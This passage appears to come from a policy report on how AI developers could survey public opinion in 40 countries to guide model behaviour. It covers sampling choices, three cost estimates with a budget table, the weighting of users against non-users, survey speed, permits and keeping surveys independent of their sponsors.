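Tests of mixed samples have produced conflicting results. In *The Need for a Recurring Large-Scale Benchmarking Survey* (2024), a mix of 30 per cent probability respondents and 70 per cent volunteers came closest to the true number of births in the United States over about a decade, with an error of 0.2 per cent. But the uncertainty intervals for all 11 mixes included the true number, so this is weak evidence for any particular mix. *The Accuracy of Measurements* found that mixed samples did worse than pure probability samples, and that opt-in samples did worst. Pew Research Center has suggested that the effect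 may vary by subgroup.

A developer that surveys both a probability sample and volunteers should ask both groups the same questions and compare the results before combining them. With 1,000 interviews in the probability sample, it could usually detect a bias of 6 percentage points among the volunteers but would often miss one of 3. If the two samples clearly disagree, it should publish the probability sample's result as its estimate and use the volunteers to understand people's reasons.

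### Three budgets for 40 countries

The public prices are old or incomplete, so each budget below has a low, middle and high estimate. All three exclude the developer's own staff costs and assume that surveys are possible in all 40 countries.

A full face-to-face survey would interview 1,000 people in each of 40 countries, or 40,000 in total. The low estimate uses Afrobarometer's data collection cost of US$77 per interview. The middle estimate uses US$203, which also covers Afrobarometer's survey staff, training and travel. The high estimate uses US$203 per interview in 30 countries and US$1.3 million for each of 10 rich countries, roughly the size of Britain's grant for the World Values Survey.

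**A purchased module** would put about 20 short questions to the same number of people. The Gates Foundation's *World Bank and the Foundation Team Up to Improve Financial Data Collection* (2010) is the best public guide to its price. It announced US$11 million for three rounds of the Findex in 150 countries, or about US$24,000 per country and round, but this was a grant for the whole project, not a quote from Gallup. The middle estimate adds 50% to that figure for inflation since 2010, and the high estimate doubles the middle one in case a company pays more than a foundation. The low estimate assumes the module costs a sixth of a US$43 interview, in proportion to the 10 minutes it would take.

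**An online survey with selected probability samples** would recruit 2,000 volunteers in each of the 40 countries and hold 1,000 face-to-face interviews in 10 of them. YouGov's *Omnibus Ratecard 2017* (2017) listed a price per question of US$500 for 1,000 people in Egypt and US$250 for 500 in India, which is 50 cents per answer in both. At that price, asking 80,000 people 20 questions would cost US$800,000, or about US$1.1 million after inflation. The low estimate is half this because a large order might earn a discount, and the high estimate is double because rich countries might cost more. The face-to-face interviews would cost US$77, US$203 or US$325 each, with the last figure covering all of Afrobarometer's spending.

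| Design | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full face-to-face survey | US$3.1 million | US$8.1 million | US$19 million |
| Purchased module | US$0.3 million | US$1.5 million | US$2.9 million |
| Online survey, with probability samples in 10 countries | US$1.3 million | US$3.1 million | US$5.4 million |

The module has the lowest total cost, but its cost per question is not especially low. In the middle estimates, each of its 20 questions costs about US$73,000, while an hour-long survey with 100 questions would cost about US$81,000 per question. A full survey is therefore reasonable value for a group of developers with many questions, but poor value for one company with 20.

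The third design leaves 30 countries with volunteers only, and data from the other 10 cannot show how biased those volunteers are. Simulated respondents would not fill the gap, as *AlignSurvey* (2025) confirmed in another test. Buying access to existing probability panels would help only in some places. The United States and a few Western European countries have several, but such panels are rare in poorer regions, and *Online Surveys in Latin America* concludes that researchers there still need probability samples to describe the whole public.

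Most developers would do better to buy the module and also run the online survey. Together they would cost about US$2.5 million in the middle estimates, less than the third design, and nearly every country would have a probability sample. The developer would give up control over the timing and have to fit its most important questions into 10 minutes. It should get a quote from Gallup before deciding, because if the price were near the high estimate, the combination would cost about US$4 million, more than the middle estimate for the third design.

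### Where the survey model fits badly

Reading out four 200-word model answers for a ranking like OpenAI's would take an interviewer more than five minutes at 150 words a minute. That is half a module for one prompt, and few people would remember the first answer by the end. Interviewers could instead read short descriptions of a situation, and the developer could ask online volunteers to judge the long answers. Rosenzweig and colleagues reproduced a well-known survey experiment with people recruited on Facebook, which suggests that volunteers' responses can show how a change in wording affects opinion, even when they don't reliably show how common an opinion is. The developer would still have to assume that people offline would judge the long answers much as the volunteers do.

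Many people interviewed at home will never have used a chatbot, and critics can reasonably doubt whether their answers mean much. But these people can still say whether a machine should tell an employer about a job applicant's illness. Open questions would work especially badly for them, because even chatbot users mention only what comes to mind first and may leave out things they take for granted, as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) warns about its own data.

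Users live with the defaults every day, so it is reasonable for their opinions to count for more when a default affects only the user. That argument is much weaker for requests that could harm somebody else.

A survey can show whether giving AI users more weight than non-users would change the result, though it cannot determine how much more weight they should get. Suppose 30 per cent of adults use AI, and 40 per cent of users and 60 per cent of non-users want a refusal. With equal weights, 54 per cent of adults want the refusal. That falls to 51 per cent if each user counts double and 49 per cent if each counts triple. The majority changes when a user counts for about 2.3 non-users. A developer could publish that number and defend the weight it chose, but only if it had surveyed both groups.

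AI models change within months, while a round of the World Values Survey or Afrobarometer takes years. Most of that time is spent raising money and moving from country to country rather than interviewing. Gallup generally finishes a country in two to four weeks. Afrobarometer took 12 days to complete a telephone survey on presidential term limits in Zimbabwe, with a target of 1,200 interviews. In the United States, SSRS accepts final questions on a Monday, starts surveying 1,000 members of its probability panel that Friday and delivers the results the following Tuesday. It charges US$1,000 per question for the first four. Fast surveys in 40 countries would still need translations and permits, so a developer would probably have to limit urgent questions to follow-up calls in a few countries.

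Governments may refuse a permit to a foreign AI company that wants to ask their citizens about politics or surveillance. Working through a local partner helps, as the Danish Embassy's survey in Uganda shows, but an embassy may arouse less suspicion than a company that also collects personal data. The developer should not hide its role to get a permit. It should tell respondents who is paying for the survey. To measure whether this changes their answers, it could tell a random half at the start and the rest at the end. Some governments will still refuse, and the developer will then have to rely on the substitutes for missing countries, despite their weaknesses.

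Hiring a respected polling company does not make a survey independent of its sponsor. Gallup refuses partisan clients but accepts commercial ones. Its internal review board checks that the World Poll protects respondents' welfare and does not overburden them, which is separate from whether a client's questions are slanted. A sceptic could add that pooled funding only replaces one company that has a stake in the results with several, all of which would prefer the public to favour light restrictions on AI.

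AI developers that sponsor surveys would do best to give up control of both the wording and the publication date. They could pay into a fund for several years at a time, and a committee with no members from the companies could choose the questions and release the data to everyone on the same day. The companies could then no longer keep awkward results private, which may be why none of them has set up such a fund. A single company could take a partial step by giving outside researchers the final say over its questionnaire.
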